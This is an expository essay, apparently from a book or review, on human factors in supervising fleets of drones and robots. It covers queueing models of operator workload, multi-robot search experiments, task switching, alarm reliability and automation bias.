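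The two jobs also become harder for different reasons. An air traffic controller has to keep aircraft apart, so difficulty depends on the number of pairs that could come into conflict, which rises from 55 with eleven aircraft to 136 with seventeen. The missile controller mainly had to match missiles to targets, and could rule out most matches by looking at the matrix. Each aircraft also had a pilot aboard to deal with trouble the controller missed. A similar limit in such different jobs could reflect something general about human attention, but it could just as well be a coincidence. Cummings and colleagues acknowledge that their results are narrow in scope.

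### Why one more vehicle can cost so much

Performance can fall suddenly even if the operator works as fast and as well as before. Cummings and Mitchell describe people as serial processors, who can solve only one complex problem at a time. They can switch quickly between problems, but the problems they aren't working on still have to wait. The length of the wait can be calculated with queueing theory, which engineers developed for systems such as telephone exchanges.

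Suppose requests for help arrive at random and each takes the operator 30 seconds on average. Call that average S, the mean wait W, and her utilization *u*. A new request has to wait until she has finished everything ahead of it. Requests arrive at a rate of *u*/S, and each stays with her for W + S seconds, so the average number already there is *u*(W + S)/S. Each of those takes S seconds to finish, which means that the new request waits *u*(W + S). Setting this equal to W and solving gives:

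W = S × *u* / (1 − *u*)

The mean wait is 30 seconds at 50 percent utilization, 70 seconds at 70 percent and 270 seconds at 90 percent. If each vehicle adds 10 percentage points to her utilization, these are fleets of five, seven and nine vehicles. Going from five to seven adds 40 seconds to the wait, while going from seven to nine adds 200. With a tenth vehicle she would have no spare time, and the queue would keep growing until the mission ended.

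The wait grows so quickly because an operator needs spare time to catch up when requests come in clusters. At 50 percent utilization, she soon works through a cluster in the quiet period that follows. At 90 percent, she has little quiet time, so the next cluster often arrives before she has finished the last.

The formula assumes that requests arrive independently at a constant average rate, and that task lengths vary widely, with many short tasks and a few long ones. (If every task took exactly 30 seconds, the waits would be half as long.) It also assumes that the operator notices each request at once, handles requests in the order they arrive, and works at the same speed under pressure. Finally, it assumes that the session is long enough for the queue to settle around its average, which a short mission may not be.

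The formula also assumes that requests arrive at the same rate however many are waiting. This is often wrong for vehicles. A search drone that has stopped in front of a power line, for example, makes no new requests until it has been helped. When vehicles wait like this, a longer queue leaves fewer of them working, so new requests arrive more slowly.

The table compares the two cases. In the first, each vehicle generates a request every 300 seconds on average, even if an earlier request is still waiting. In the second, each vehicle works alone for an average of 270 seconds, then waits for the operator, whose help takes an average of 30 seconds, before it starts again. A single vehicle takes up 10 percent of the operator's time in both cases.

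| Vehicles | Utilization, steady requests | Mean wait | Utilization, waiting vehicles silent | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 30 s | 48% | 16 s |
| 7 | 70% | 70 s | 64% | 29 s |
| 9 | 90% | 270 s | 78% | 48 s |
| 12 | over capacity | keeps growing | 92% | 93 s |
| 16 | over capacity | keeps growing | 99% | 185 s |

When waiting vehicles stay silent, each vehicle in a fleet of nine waits an average of 48 seconds instead of 270, and the wait stays finite at any fleet size. But additional vehicles eventually contribute almost nothing. With 12 vehicles, about 8.3 are working on their own at any moment. With 16, about 8.9 are, so the four extra vehicles add only about 0.6 of a working vehicle. The number can never exceed nine, because the operator can restart only two vehicles a minute and each then works for four and a half minutes. This limit is the neglect time divided by the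 interaction time, as in the original fan-out formula.

Whether supervision collapses or merely stops improving therefore depends partly on where the requests come from. If they come from the vehicles' own problems, the workload more or less limits itself, because a vehicle waiting for help makes no new requests. Enemy targets and emergency calls do not become less frequent when the operator falls behind. Waiting can also make a vehicle's problem worse. A drone circling over a street, for example, may run low on battery and then need a new landing site as well as a new route. The operator's effort per vehicle then rises as the queue gets longer, and even a fleet whose waiting vehicles make no new requests could overwhelm the operator.

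### Did the missiles form a queue?

The missile experiment resembles a queue in that targets appeared whether or not the controller was ready. But new targets appeared at the same intervals whether the controller had 8 missiles or 16. The extra missiles must therefore have made the work heavier in some other way, probably by giving people more to monitor and more options to compare for each target.

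The similar results at the two tempos also don't fit a simple queue very well. With 16 missiles, performance was degraded and people's time was fully taken up whether targets came every two minutes or every four. In a simple queue, halving the number of requests should help an overloaded person enormously. In the example above, it would reduce her utilization from 90 to 45 percent and the mean wait from 270 seconds to about 25. If waiting targets had been the main problem, people should have coped much better at the slower tempo.

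This suggests that a large part of the work came from the missiles and remained when the targets slowed down. Keeping track of 16 flights takes time even if nothing happens to them. A controller who has lost track of them also has to work out their status again before she can choose one, so each decision takes longer. Queueing may still have made performance worse during busy moments, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

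Cummings and colleagues explain the decline with the Yerkes-Dodson law, a 1908 principle that they adapt to workload. It holds that performance is best at a moderate level of arousal and falls when arousal is too high or too low, though low arousal matters more for people with little to do. On this account, pressure makes a person decide more slowly or less well. In a simple queue, decisions start late but are as quick and as good as before.

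An experimenter could separate the two explanations by recording how long each target waited before the controller began to deal with it, how long the decision then took, and whether the choice was right. The overall score that Cummings describes combined the speed and accuracy of decisions, so the same low score could come from a late start, a slow decision or a poor choice. Knowing which it was would help a designer, because better advice might speed up a slow decision, but a late start calls for fewer tasks or a second person.

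### Is 70 percent a cliff?

Cummings and Guerlain concluded that 70 percent utilization was a valid threshold for predicting a significant decline in performance, and that it might be general enough to help predict how many operators a system needs. Cummings and Mitchell later cited that study and two others for the claim that people perform significantly worse above 70 percent utilization.

The rule is attractive because the same limit applies to missiles, drones and submarines. A designer would add up the expected work and hire another person when utilization passed 70 percent. But the missile experiment is weak support for a precise number. It tested only three fleet sizes, with a large step between the last acceptable fleet and the first unacceptable one. Data like these can fit a threshold of 65 or 80 percent as well as 70.

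Queueing theory gives no reason to expect a sudden drop in performance at 70 percent utilization either, because the mean wait climbs at a smoothly increasing rate as utilization rises. With 30-second tasks, one more percentage point of utilization adds about 1.2 seconds to the mean wait at 50 percent, 3.3 seconds at 70 percent and 30 seconds at 90 percent.

When tasks have deadlines, a gradual decline in performance can seem sudden. Suppose a missile can be diverted to a new target only if the controller starts on it within two minutes. By the same queueing model, a controller working at the same speed throughout would miss that deadline for about 7 percent of requests at 50 percent utilization, 21 percent at 70 percent and 60 percent at 90 percent.

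The acceptable level of utilization depends on how long a vehicle can wait. In this example, the limit is 67 percent if vehicles can wait a minute on average and 91 percent if they can wait five. So 70 percent is a reasonable rule of thumb when a problem can wait about twice as long as it takes to solve. It would be too high for drones about to collide and needlessly strict for drones that can land and wait.

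The threshold also depends on how researchers measure utilization. Cummings and Mitchell count time spent perceiving and thinking as well as acting, so an operator at 70 percent by their definition would have a lower figure if only mouse clicks were counted.

Averages can also mislead. Cummings and colleagues note that military operations often consist of long inactive periods followed by short, intense ones. An operator who is 55 percent busy for twenty minutes and completely overwhelmed for ten averages 70 percent over the half hour. That average puts her at the rule's limit, even though she was well past it for those ten minutes.

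Other research supports the idea that workload matters as well as the number of vehicles. *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles* (Clare et al.) describes an experiment in which software prompted operators to review and change the plan at various intervals. Operators could replan whenever they liked, so the prompts were supposed to help, but more frequent prompts worsened both operator and system performance. This is evidence that too many decisions can hurt performance, but the experiment did not test the 70 percent figure. To do that, researchers would need to keep the task the same while setting utilization at several levels between perhaps 50 and 90 percent, then repeat the test with another task to see whether performance starts to drop at the same point.

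### What people drop first

An overloaded person has to leave something undone, ideally the least important task. Cummings repeatedly told the Navy participants that redirecting missiles came first and that they should answer chat questions only when nothing else was happening. Many of them instead became fixated on the chat and answered every question before turning to an urgent target.

Cummings classed participants as fixated if they were still answering a question ten seconds after the notice that a missile needed redirecting. These participants had lower overall scores, but the correlation was modest (−0.292, p = 0.008) and accounted for about 9 percent of the variation in scores. The p-value matches about 82 observations, or two sessions for each of 41 people. With 42 people counted once each, the same correlation would give a p-value of about 0.06. Cummings calls the analysis exploratory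 and notes that a correlation can't establish the cause. Some participants may have been slow at every task.

Operators understandably put the chat first, since a question from a superior seems to demand a reply and takes only a moment to answer. Redirecting a missile means comparing options and accepting the result. Doing quick jobs first reduces the average wait when all jobs matter equally, but it fails here because a missile's limited fuel makes redirecting it more urgent than answering a question. Participants in Cummings and Mitchell's strike simulation made a similar mistake when they kept improving the schedule while an aircraft circled over its target.

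The fixation also made response time a less reliable measure of workload. On average, people answered the chat more slowly while redirecting missiles. But someone who neglected the missiles to answer questions would reply quickly, and so appear to have spare capacity just when the main job was going wrong.

People can ignore information as well as drop tasks. During the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident, hundreds of alarms went off within a very short time. Cummings and colleagues write that the operators coped by concentrating on several wrong explanations and ignoring some of the evidence that contradicted them. A missile controller who did the same might keep sending missiles according to a plan that no longer made sense, while looking busy and decisive to observers.

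Cummings proposes a chat system that would itself delay less important messages until the operator has finished a decision. But the software has to rate importance in advance. In her example, people on two ships discuss a minor weapons fault on one of them, and the system hides the conversation from a controller on a third ship. The third ship then has a major failure, and its missiles must be handed to one of the other two. Because the controller hasn't seen the conversation, he or she doesn't know which ship is the better choice.

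To notice overload before it does damage, a designer should also record more than how busy the operator is. Utilization can't go above 100 percent, so it is the same for an operator who is barely keeping up and one who is ten tasks behind. Mobility Engineering Tech's *Queuing Model for Supervisory Control of Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* describes interfaces that represent the operator's work as separate tasks, which makes it possible to track each task's progress as well as the workload. A designer can then see how many tasks are waiting and how long the oldest has waited. If both numbers keep rising, the operator is falling behind, even if she has done every finished task well.

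## Search robots and drone swarms: the cost of switching attention

Each time an operator switches to another vehicle, she has to work out where it is, what it was doing and what it needs. A log of mouse clicks captures little of this work. Researchers at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University came closer to measuring it in a series of simulated searches for survivors, in which one person ran 4, 8 or 12 robots.

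### Four, eight and twelve robots

The robots drove through a maze-like hall with many rooms, full of chairs, desks and bricks. The operator had a row of small camera pictures from each of the robots, a large picture from the robot she had selected, and a map that the robots built with laser rangefinders. She moved a robot by placing waypoints on the map. If she saw a victim, she stopped the robot, worked out where the victim was on the map, and marked the spot.

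Lewis and Sycara describe the main experiment in *Effects of Automation on Situation Awareness in Controlling Robot Teams*. Forty-five paid participants worked in three groups of fifteen, and each participant controlled robot teams of all three sizes. One group did the whole job, one only explored, and one only searched the camera pictures while the robots followed recorded paths.

The people who did the whole job found more victims with eight robots than with four or twelve. The area they covered also peaked at eight, though a little less sharply, and they marked victims less accurately as the number of robots grew. Lee, Velagapudi and colleagues (2009) report in *How Search and its Subtasks Scale in N Robots* that workload rose with each increase in the number of robots, while performance per robot fell.

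Operators did worse with twelve robots than with eight, even though they could have parked four of them and done as well as before. The extra robots must therefore have hurt their work with the others, probably because operators had four more pictures to watch and four more robots to choose from at every turn. They may also have felt obliged to keep all twelve moving.

Lee and colleagues see the results as consistent with earlier studies that put the limit for direct human control between 8 and 12 robots. They tested only three team sizes, though, so the best number could be anywhere from five to eleven. *Scaling effects in multi-robot control* (Velagapudi, Scerri and colleagues, 2008) had reported the same pattern a year earlier in almost the same words. The participants were apparently the same too, so the two papers probably amount to one result from fifteen people.

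### Taking navigation away

The participants who only explored covered about as much ground as those who did the whole job. *Teams Organization and Performance Analysis in Autonomous Human-Robot Teams* (Wang, Lewis and Chien) reports that their workload was similar too, so relieving people of the search for victims helped them very little. But the participants who only searched the pictures found twice as many victims with twelve robots as those who did the whole job, and they reported a substantially lower workload. *Choosing autonomy modes for multirobot search* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2010) concludes that navigation is the limiting factor and the best candidate for automation.

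The comparison depended on which paths the robots followed. A path planner would have kept the robots moving constantly and shown the searchers more of the building. Paths from the people who did the whole job would have included stops at victims, revealing where the victims were. The researchers instead chose one representative path from the explorers for each team size. This avoided both problems, but part of the doubling may be due to how close the chosen paths happened to pass to the victims.

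A later experiment used a real path planner. Pairs of people ran 24 robots for 25 minutes, either setting the waypoints themselves or letting software plan the routes and steering only robots that got stuck. Wang and colleagues analyze the thirty pairs who shared control of all 24 robots. The figures are averages per pair.

| | People set the waypoints | Software planned the paths |
|---|---|---|
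| Victims found | 12.33 | 15.86 |
| Area explored | 639 m² | 730 m² |
| Times a victim left a camera's view unmarked | 43.07 | 69.71 |
| Time from selecting a robot to marking a victim | 18.58 | 31.35 |
| Error in the marked position | 0.670 | 0.521 |

Wang and colleagues give no units for the last two rows, but seconds and meters are the obvious ones.

The pairs who set the waypoints neglected many of their 24 robots. On average, 4.26 robots never received a waypoint, and about 7.66 more received only one set. Each person therefore regularly used roughly six to eight robots, which is close to the team size at which a single operator did best.

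It is less clear why pairs found more victims when software planned the robots' paths. In these thirty pairs, the number of victims found per square meter hardly differed, so the gain seems to come from covering more ground. But Lewis and Sycara, who cover all sixty pairs in the experiment, including those in which each person had their own twelve robots, report no significant difference in area, so the gain would have to come from better watching. In a small building that the robots would cover anyway, automating navigation would help little under the first explanation but still help a good deal under the second.

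Scerri, Velagapudi and colleagues (2010), in *Towards an understanding of the impact of autonomous path planning*, found that performance improved significantly when software planned the paths, but workload did not fall significantly. People who no longer have to set routes may spend the time watching more pictures and feel just as busy.

Dividing the robots between two people made less difference. In Lee, Chien and colleagues' *Human Teams for Large Scale Multirobot Control* (2009), pairs in which each person set waypoints for twelve robots searched a larger area than pairs who shared all 24, but didn't find more victims.

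### What happens during a switch

Suppose the searcher is setting a route for robot 3 when a victim appears on robot 7's camera. She has to notice the victim in one of twelve small pictures before robot 7 drives past. She then has to either finish robot 3's route, which gives robot 7 time to move on, or leave it unfinished and try to remember where she stopped.

Next she selects robot 7, finds it on the map, and works out which way it is facing and which way its camera is pointing, since the two may differ. She decides whether the shape is a person and whether another robot has already found the same person from the other side. Then she stops the robot and marks the map. When she goes back to robot 3, she has to repeat much of this, because the robot may have reached the end of its half-finished route and stopped.

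The 24-robot experiment timed two parts of this sequence. It measured how long operators took to mark a victim after the victim came into a camera's view, and how long they took after selecting the robot. When software planned the robots' paths, operators marked victims sooner after they came into view but took longer after selecting the robot, about two thirds longer in the pairs that Wang and colleagues analyze.

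Lewis and Sycara offer a plausible explanation. People who set waypoints were already looking at the map, so they knew where the robots were and which way they faced. People whose robots followed paths planned by software spent more time on the camera pictures and spotted victims sooner, but then had to find the robot on the map. Although they took longer to reorient themselves, they marked victims more accurately.

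However, the delay measured from when an operator selects a robot is a poor measure of reorientation, because the timing could start before a victim was in view. An operator might select a robot and watch its camera for 20 seconds before a victim appears. Those 20 seconds would count toward the delay, although she was searching the whole time. People who don't have to set waypoints have more time to watch one robot like this, and that alone could explain some of the difference.

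In *Effects of automation and task load on task switching during human supervision* (2010), Squire and Parasuraman had people supervise four or eight partly autonomous robots in a simulated game of capture the flag. People were slower when they switched to a different kind of action than when they repeated the same kind, and switching took even longer at a high level of automation. The number of robots did not affect the extra time needed to switch.

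These were switches between kinds of action, though, and switching between robots may add more or less time. Participants also chose when to switch. If they tended to switch when the game became difficult, some of the extra time would be due to the difficulty.

In Crandall and Cummings's maze, too, an intervention took about as long with eight robots as with two, but with eight, people attended less often to the robot that most needed help. If both results hold more widely, a larger team makes supervision harder mainly because the operator has to switch more often and is more likely to pick the wrong robot, while each switch takes about as long as before.

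Reorientation is hard to time separately because nothing visible marks its beginning or end. The operator may start thinking about robot 7 while she is still clicking on robot 3, and she may decide what to do before she fully understands where robot 7 is. Most studies therefore count reorientation as part of interaction time. Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, argues that existing fan-out models make overly optimistic predictions because their variables mix the robot's capability with the person's behavior. Reorientation time is a good example of this mixing, since it depends on both how far the robot has traveled since the operator last looked and how much she remembers. In the maze, however, the estimates were mostly too low, so the direction of the error may vary.

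An experimenter could better isolate the effect of switching by timing the operator as she marks the same victim on a robot she is already controlling and on one she has to turn to. The difference between the two times would be how long the switch takes, provided she hadn't already been glancing at the other robot, which an eye tracker could check.

*Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction* (Hussein and Abbass, 2018) reviews research that links constant task switching with slower responses and more errors. People can take a long time to recover their awareness of the main task after an interruption. Multitasking also adds more to workload when the tasks resemble each other, which is a problem for an operator who has to tell apart a dozen identical robots in similar rooms.

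### Why switching less is not the answer

Despite these findings, staying with one robot as long as possible may not be best. Lewis and Sycara report that in their earlier studies, people who switched between robots more often did better at finding victims. They suspect that people who switched less missed victims while they were busy with another robot. The correlation doesn't prove this, since skilled operators may simply do everything faster, including switching. But it does suggest that staying with one robot risks missing victims on the others when a live picture can show a victim for only a few seconds.

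One way to avoid this problem is to let operators look at images later. In the panorama version of the search, a robot stopped at the end of its route, photographed its surroundings and stored the panorama on the map for the operator to view when she had time. Among people using panoramas, how often they switched was no longer related to how well they did.

The researchers expected static panoramas to help most with large teams. *Scaling Effects for Streaming Videos vs. Static panorama in Multi-Robot Search* (Velagapudi, Lee and colleagues, 2009) compared them with live video for teams of 4, 8 and 12 robots. People found about as many victims with either, but marked them more accurately with live video. Lewis and Sycara suggest that live video let people drive closer to a victim and judge the distance better.

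The panoramas let the operator search without hurrying, but she still had to navigate every robot. The earlier experiment suggests that navigation is the limiting factor, which would explain why people did not find more victims. Brooks, Scerri and colleagues, in *Asynchronous Control with ATR for Large Robot Teams*, took the idea further with software that searches the robots' video and selects a small number of images that together cover much of the area. The operator views these images in a queue and doesn't have to choose between robots until she finds something.

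### When the swarm changes size

The number of vehicles a person supervises also changes during a mission, when batteries run down or a colleague hands over part of her group. In their vanishing-drone studies, Hunt and colleagues tested how such changes affect the person watching by comparing each short clip with the one before it.

Sixteen people watched clips of swarms of 4 to 20 drones, and the number of drones stayed the same or changed by two from one clip to the next. Another eighteen watched swarms of 8 to 24, with changes of up to 16. Hunt and colleagues showed each transition equally often, which let them compare, for example, a clip of 10 drones that followed one of 12 with a clip of 10 that followed another 10.

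After the size decreased by two, people's workload ratings tended to stay higher than when it had not changed, which Hunt and colleagues call "workload residue." After it increased by two, ratings tended to stay lower, which they call "easing in." The same pattern appeared with changes of four, although less clearly for decreases. Accuracy again showed no clear pattern.

With changes of eight, accuracy instead fell after increases and rose after decreases, and this pattern seemed to persist with changes of twelve. Hunt and colleagues think a large change startles people into a mental reset. Participants described big increases as stressful or disorienting, and rated their surprise slightly higher for increases (about 2.3 on a five-point scale) than for decreases (about 1.9).

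A simpler explanation for the small changes is that people who rate one clip after another may stay close to their last answer. Someone who has just given 12 drones a 5 will probably not go far below 5 for 10 drones, and someone who has just rated 8 drones will probably start from a lower number. This would produce the reported pattern without any leftover load, and would explain why accuracy did not change along with the ratings. Several participants in fact said they felt relieved when the number of drones dropped. The accuracy result for changes of eight is harder to explain this way, because answers about a vanished drone are either right or wrong.

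The evidence for that result is still weak. Only three pairs of sizes in the study differ by eight, and each transition has about 54 answers, so chance alone could easily move a percentage by six or seven points. Hunt and colleagues report standard errors but no significance tests.

The participants also had little in common with drone operators. They were recruited through Prolific, an online panel, and trained with a five-minute video and a short practice round. To continue, they had to get at least three of seven practice answers right. Someone guessing among the four colors would pass about a quarter of the time. Participants only monitored, and did not have to command or rescue any robots. Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that software could often flag a missing drone automatically, and that a real operator would spend more time assigning tasks and dealing with new problems.

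They recommend adding drones a few at a time and using larger changes to clear the residue. The accuracy results give some support to keeping additions small, so a colleague who has to hand over eight drones might do better to pass them over two at a time. A sudden large reduction is harder to arrange, because somebody else has to take the drones. An equally large increase might also reset the operator's ratings, but it would reduce accuracy.

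### Commanding the group and diagnosing one vehicle

An operator who gives one command to a whole group doesn't have to choose which robot to serve next, find it on the map or remember the half-finished route of the one she left. Kolling, Nunnally and Lewis compare two forms of group control, selection and beacons, in *Towards Human Control of Robot Swarms*. With selection, the operator picks out a set of robots and commands them, so she still needs to know which robots are where. With a beacon, she influences whatever robots are near it, without having to single them out.

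The cost of noticing remains, and a group picture can even make a single stopped robot harder to see.

If one robot needs a diagnosis, most of the other work of switching attention returns. The operator has to leave the group picture, find the robot, open its camera and work out what has gone wrong. Reorientation may take even longer than with individual control, because she never gave this robot its own instructions and has to find out what the software told it to do before she can judge whether it is doing it. The time from selection to marking was longer with software paths, which may be a mild example of this.

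Taking control of one robot in a group can also delay the others. In *Improving Human Performance Using Mixed Granularity of Control in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (Patel and Pinciroli, 2019), 14 pairs of students used tablets to direct eight real robots that pushed two objects into place. A user could drag a virtual object to its destination and let the software move the robots, or drag a single robot. If that robot belonged to a team moving an object, the others paused until it arrived. In a tightly coordinated task, the whole team may therefore have to wait while the operator attends to one robot.

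Patel and Pinciroli also tested pairs of students in which one could only move objects, using group-level commands, while the other positioned individual robots precisely at the end. The student who moved objects had much less to do but felt more out of the loop. When both students could use either kind of control, they no longer differed significantly in how many commands they gave. Those who had previously only moved objects reported more mental effort and concentration. Commands to single robots thus added work but also gave people a reason to keep following the task.

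Even a change of view can make an operator lose track of the overall situation. In early versions of *FleetScape*, selecting a drone made the map center on it, turn, zoom in and follow it. This brought pilots to the drone quickly, but they told Xu and colleagues that it disrupted their awareness of the wider mission. The final version zooms in more gently and puts a marker above the drone. A separate small map keeps the whole fleet in view, so a pilot who has finished with one drone has less work to do to recover an overall view of the mission.

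Group commands therefore help less the more often individual vehicles need diagnosis. If forty drones each need a person to resolve a fault once every two hours, the operator gets a new fault every three minutes on average. At 90 seconds each, including the time to find the drone and understand its situation, these faults take up half her time, even if commands to the group take almost none.

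## Supervising automation that makes mistakes

An operator can easily recognize a stopped drone once she looks at it, but a drone flying smoothly to the wrong street is harder to spot because it looks the same on the screen as one flying to the right street. To notice the error, she has to know where the drone should be going. The more decisions software makes, the more of her work consists of judging them.

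### Approving, vetoing or doing it by hand

In *Human Interaction with Levels of Automation and Decision-Aid Fidelity* (2002), Heath Ruff, S. Narayanan and Mark Draper had twelve people supervise one, two and four simulated aircraft in a search for targets, using manual control, management by consent and management by exception. Some had software whose advice was always right, and the others had software that was wrong 5 percent of the time. Nobody told either group how reliable its software was.

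Management by consent performed clearly better than both manual control and management by exception. Cummings and Mitchell report in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* that the results for exception were mixed, so only consent's first place is reasonably secure. A likely reason for its lead is that people who have to approve each action must at least look at it, while the software saves them the work of finding the target.

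The lead disappeared in two follow-up experiments that Ruff, Gloria Calhoun and colleagues describe in *HPSAA II (Human Performance, Situation Awareness and Automation) Technology Conference*, proceedings edited by Vincenzi (2004). In the first, sixteen people supervised two or four aircraft. Software marked suspected targets in the aircraft's photographs and proposed new routes, and people had to correct the marks and accept or reject the routes. The software was right about 75 percent of the time for half the participants and almost always right for the rest. Under management by exception, it acted on a photograph after 40 seconds and on a route after 15 seconds unless the person objected.

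People were slower with four aircraft than with two, and they made more errors with the less reliable software. Results hardly differed between consent and exception, because people with veto power were in effect approving everything by hand. Under either arrangement, people dealt with a photograph in about 12 seconds, long before the 40 seconds ran out.

Operators worked hard to supervise four aircraft. The aircraft produced 66 photographs in a 16-minute session, which would take about 13 minutes to handle at 12 seconds each. That would leave about 3 minutes for the 16 route proposals and a panel of warning lights, although some of the 12 seconds may have gone to other tasks.

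In the second experiment, Ruff and colleagues cut the time limits to as little as 15 seconds for photographs and 10 for routes. The software processed 12.4 percent of the photographs by itself, or about eight in a session. In the less reliable version, roughly two of those eight would have been wrong if the errors were evenly spread. People rated their workload higher with the short limit than with the long one, but only under management by exception. They also hurried through the photographs, apparently to process them before the software did.

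Designers who expect management by exception to reduce workload assume that the operator will let most actions proceed unchecked. These participants knew that the software made mistakes, so they treated the time limit for a veto as a deadline for checking its actions. That seems reasonable, but with forty aircraft they would have had to let most actions proceed unchecked.

An operator with a veto must also decide when to use it. If she steps in early, she may overrule software that was about to fix the problem, and she can't easily justify the interruption. If she waits until the software is clearly wrong, she takes over after the situation has deteriorated and has less time to understand it.

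### False alarms and missed alarms

Monitoring software can make two kinds of mistake. It can raise an alarm when nothing is wrong, or stay silent when something is. Stephen Dixon and Christopher Wickens compared them in an experiment in the Vincenzi proceedings. Students each flew one simulated drone through ten mission legs while searching for camouflaged targets and watching gauges for system failures. (The abstract counts 24 students and the method section 32. The statistics fit 32.)

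Dixon and Wickens tested four groups. One had no alarm, and a second had an alarm that was 80 percent reliable. The other two had alarms that were 60 percent reliable, one giving three false alarms for every miss and the other giving three misses for every false alarm. The researchers told people roughly how reliable their alarm was and which kind of error it tended to make.

People with the better alarm found 93 percent of the camouflaged targets, compared with 76 percent for people with no alarm, presumably because the alarm let them look at the gauges less. The two poorer alarms brought no benefit, and under high workload they made people slower to find targets than having no alarm.

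The table gives the average time people took to detect a real failure while they were busy inspecting a target.

| Alarm | When it sounded correctly | When it stayed silent |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly false alarms | 13.9 s | 26.1 s |
| Mostly misses | 4.0 s | 23.3 s |

False alarms made people slow to respond to real ones. People tended to finish what they were doing first, and then they checked the gauges to see whether the alarm was true. False alarms therefore reduce what researchers call compliance, which means acting on an alarm.

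Missed alarms instead reduce reliance, which is the willingness to assume that nothing is wrong when the alarm is silent. People with the alarm that often missed failures responded to it almost at once, since it was usually right when it sounded. But they had to keep glancing at the gauges, which seems to have made them forget other things. They called up their flight instructions again 8.5 times on average, compared with 3 for people with no alarm.

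The times in the right-hand column are more worrying. People took more than 23 seconds to notice a failure that the alarm had missed, even in the group that knew to expect misses, and a failure lasted only 30 seconds before the screen flashed red. The 26.1-second figure is based on very few cases, because that alarm missed only one failure per mission, but people in the other group each encountered three.

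Dixon and Wickens conclude that false alarms may harm the monitoring task more than misses do. Their earlier experiment had found the two about equally harmful, and they could not explain the discrepancy. They also mention a proposed threshold of about 70 percent reliability, below which an aid is worse than no aid. They note exceptions on both sides of that threshold, so I would not design a system around it.

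Larger fleets make both problems worse. Suppose a drone's gauges take two seconds to check and need checking every half minute. If the operator can't trust the alarm to catch every fault, she has to check the gauges herself, which takes about 7 percent of her time with one drone and all of it with fifteen. For false alarms, suppose each drone gives one every two hours and has a real fault, which also sets off the alarm, once every twenty. Ten in eleven alarms are then false, however many drones she has. But she hears one false alarm every two hours with one drone and ten an hour with twenty, so she learns to ignore alarms much sooner with the larger fleet.

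In *Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (2012), Jessie Chen and Michael Barnes of the US Army Research Laboratory tested RoboLeader, a software assistant that coordinated a group of simulated ground robots and suggested new routes as the battlefield changed. Missions took less time when RoboLeader worked perfectly. In a second experiment, they made it prone to either false alarms or misses, at 60 or 90 percent reliability. The kind of error affected how well people found targets, edited routes and kept track of the situation, all of which depend on scanning the screen. In both experiments, people with better spatial ability did better at such tasks, so a number of robots that suits one operator may be too many for another.

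An alarm that works still helps a great deal. Wickens, Dixon and Chang (2003), in *Using Interference Models to Predict Performance in a Multiple-Task UAV Environment*, had 24 pilots fly one simulated drone and then two. Adding the second drone made them worse at all three tasks: flying to assigned points and reporting on them, spotting other targets, and monitoring the aircraft's systems. An autopilot reduced the loss, and so did presenting some information by sound. Sound was especially useful for system failures, because pilots could listen for a fault while looking elsewhere.

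### Two hundred checks for four errors

Automation bias and complacency both lead operators to miss the software's mistakes. An operator with automation bias sees a recommendation and accepts it because the computer made it. A complacent operator expects the system to be working, so she monitors it too little and may never see the recommendation. Automation bias is the greater danger under management by consent, because nothing happens until the operator approves. Under management by exception, the software acts unless the operator intervenes, so complacency is enough to let a wrong action through.

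A large fleet makes both more likely, even in a conscientious operator. Suppose she supervises 20 vehicles that each make 10 recommendations an hour, and 2 percent of the recommendations are wrong. She then has to check 200 recommendations an hour to find 4 errors.

If a proper check takes 15 seconds, 200 checks take 50 minutes, leaving her ten minutes an hour for everything else. If a proper check catches 90 percent of errors and a five-second glance catches 30 percent, proper checks would catch 3.6 of the 4 errors, while glances would catch 1.2 but free more than half an hour. When three vehicles are waiting for help, glancing will seem the better choice, and because 49 in 50 recommendations are right, it will almost never lead her to accept a wrong one.

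Better software does little to help with this. If only 0.5 percent of the recommendations were wrong, there would be one error an hour instead of four, but she would still have to check all 200 recommendations to find it. Her employer might well respond to the lower error rate by giving her 80 vehicles. She would then have 800 recommendations an hour, with 4.5 seconds to check each one, and there would again be four errors an hour.

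It makes sense to check a system less often if it rarely fails, and to check most often the vehicles where an error would do the most harm. Complacency means checking less than the risk justifies, so to detect it an experimenter has to work out how often people should have checked, not just count the errors they missed.

A NASA experiment shows that attending to one aircraft delays help for another, even with working alarms. In *A Detect and Avoid System in the Context of Multiple-Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, Monk, Rorie and colleagues gave active-duty drone pilots one, three or five simulated aircraft. Software warned of approaching traffic, and the pilots had to steer clear. When the only threatened aircraft was one the pilot was not viewing, the pilot took 15 seconds on average to make the first avoiding maneuver. That average rose to 30 seconds when the aircraft on view was threatened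 at the same moment. Overall response time was almost the same with five aircraft as with three.

The pilots mostly kept a safe distance from other traffic and let their mission performance decline instead, which was the right priority. But a loud alarm had directed their attention, whereas an operator gets no alarm when a recommendation is wrong and has to find time to examine it while other vehicles visibly need help.

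The four-aircraft strike simulation provides some evidence about what happens when she doesn't. Sometimes a superior canceled a target, and participants learned of it through the chat box. Cummings and Mitchell counted seven attacks on canceled targets in the busy sessions and one in the quieter ones. People whose software fired unless they vetoed it attacked more canceled targets than people who used the colored timeline, with or without advice, and fired by hand. The veto group also scored highest on questions about the current situation, so they seemed to know what was going on and still let the wrong attacks happen.

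Cummings and Mitchell see this as evidence of automation bias, but I find the evidence weak. The differences between the groups, each of three people, were not statistically significant. The group with the plain text table also attacked more canceled targets, and automatic firing can't explain those mistakes because its members gave every firing command themselves. Some participants may have missed the chat message or forgotten it under pressure. The effect of workload was significant, which suggests that a veto is least dependable when the operator is busiest.

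### When there is too little to do

Taking work away from the operator creates different problems, boredom and distraction. In *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (2013), Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues had people supervise a group of simulated vehicles for four hours. Software did most of the scheduling, sometimes imperfectly, and needed input from the person only once every 10, 20 or 30 minutes.

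Participants were distracted for almost half the time, but this did not always lower their scores. Four of the top five were distracted for more than a third of the time. The second-best participant was distracted for almost a third of the session and scored only 1 percent below the best. He looked away and came back at regular intervals, often enough to help the software when necessary.

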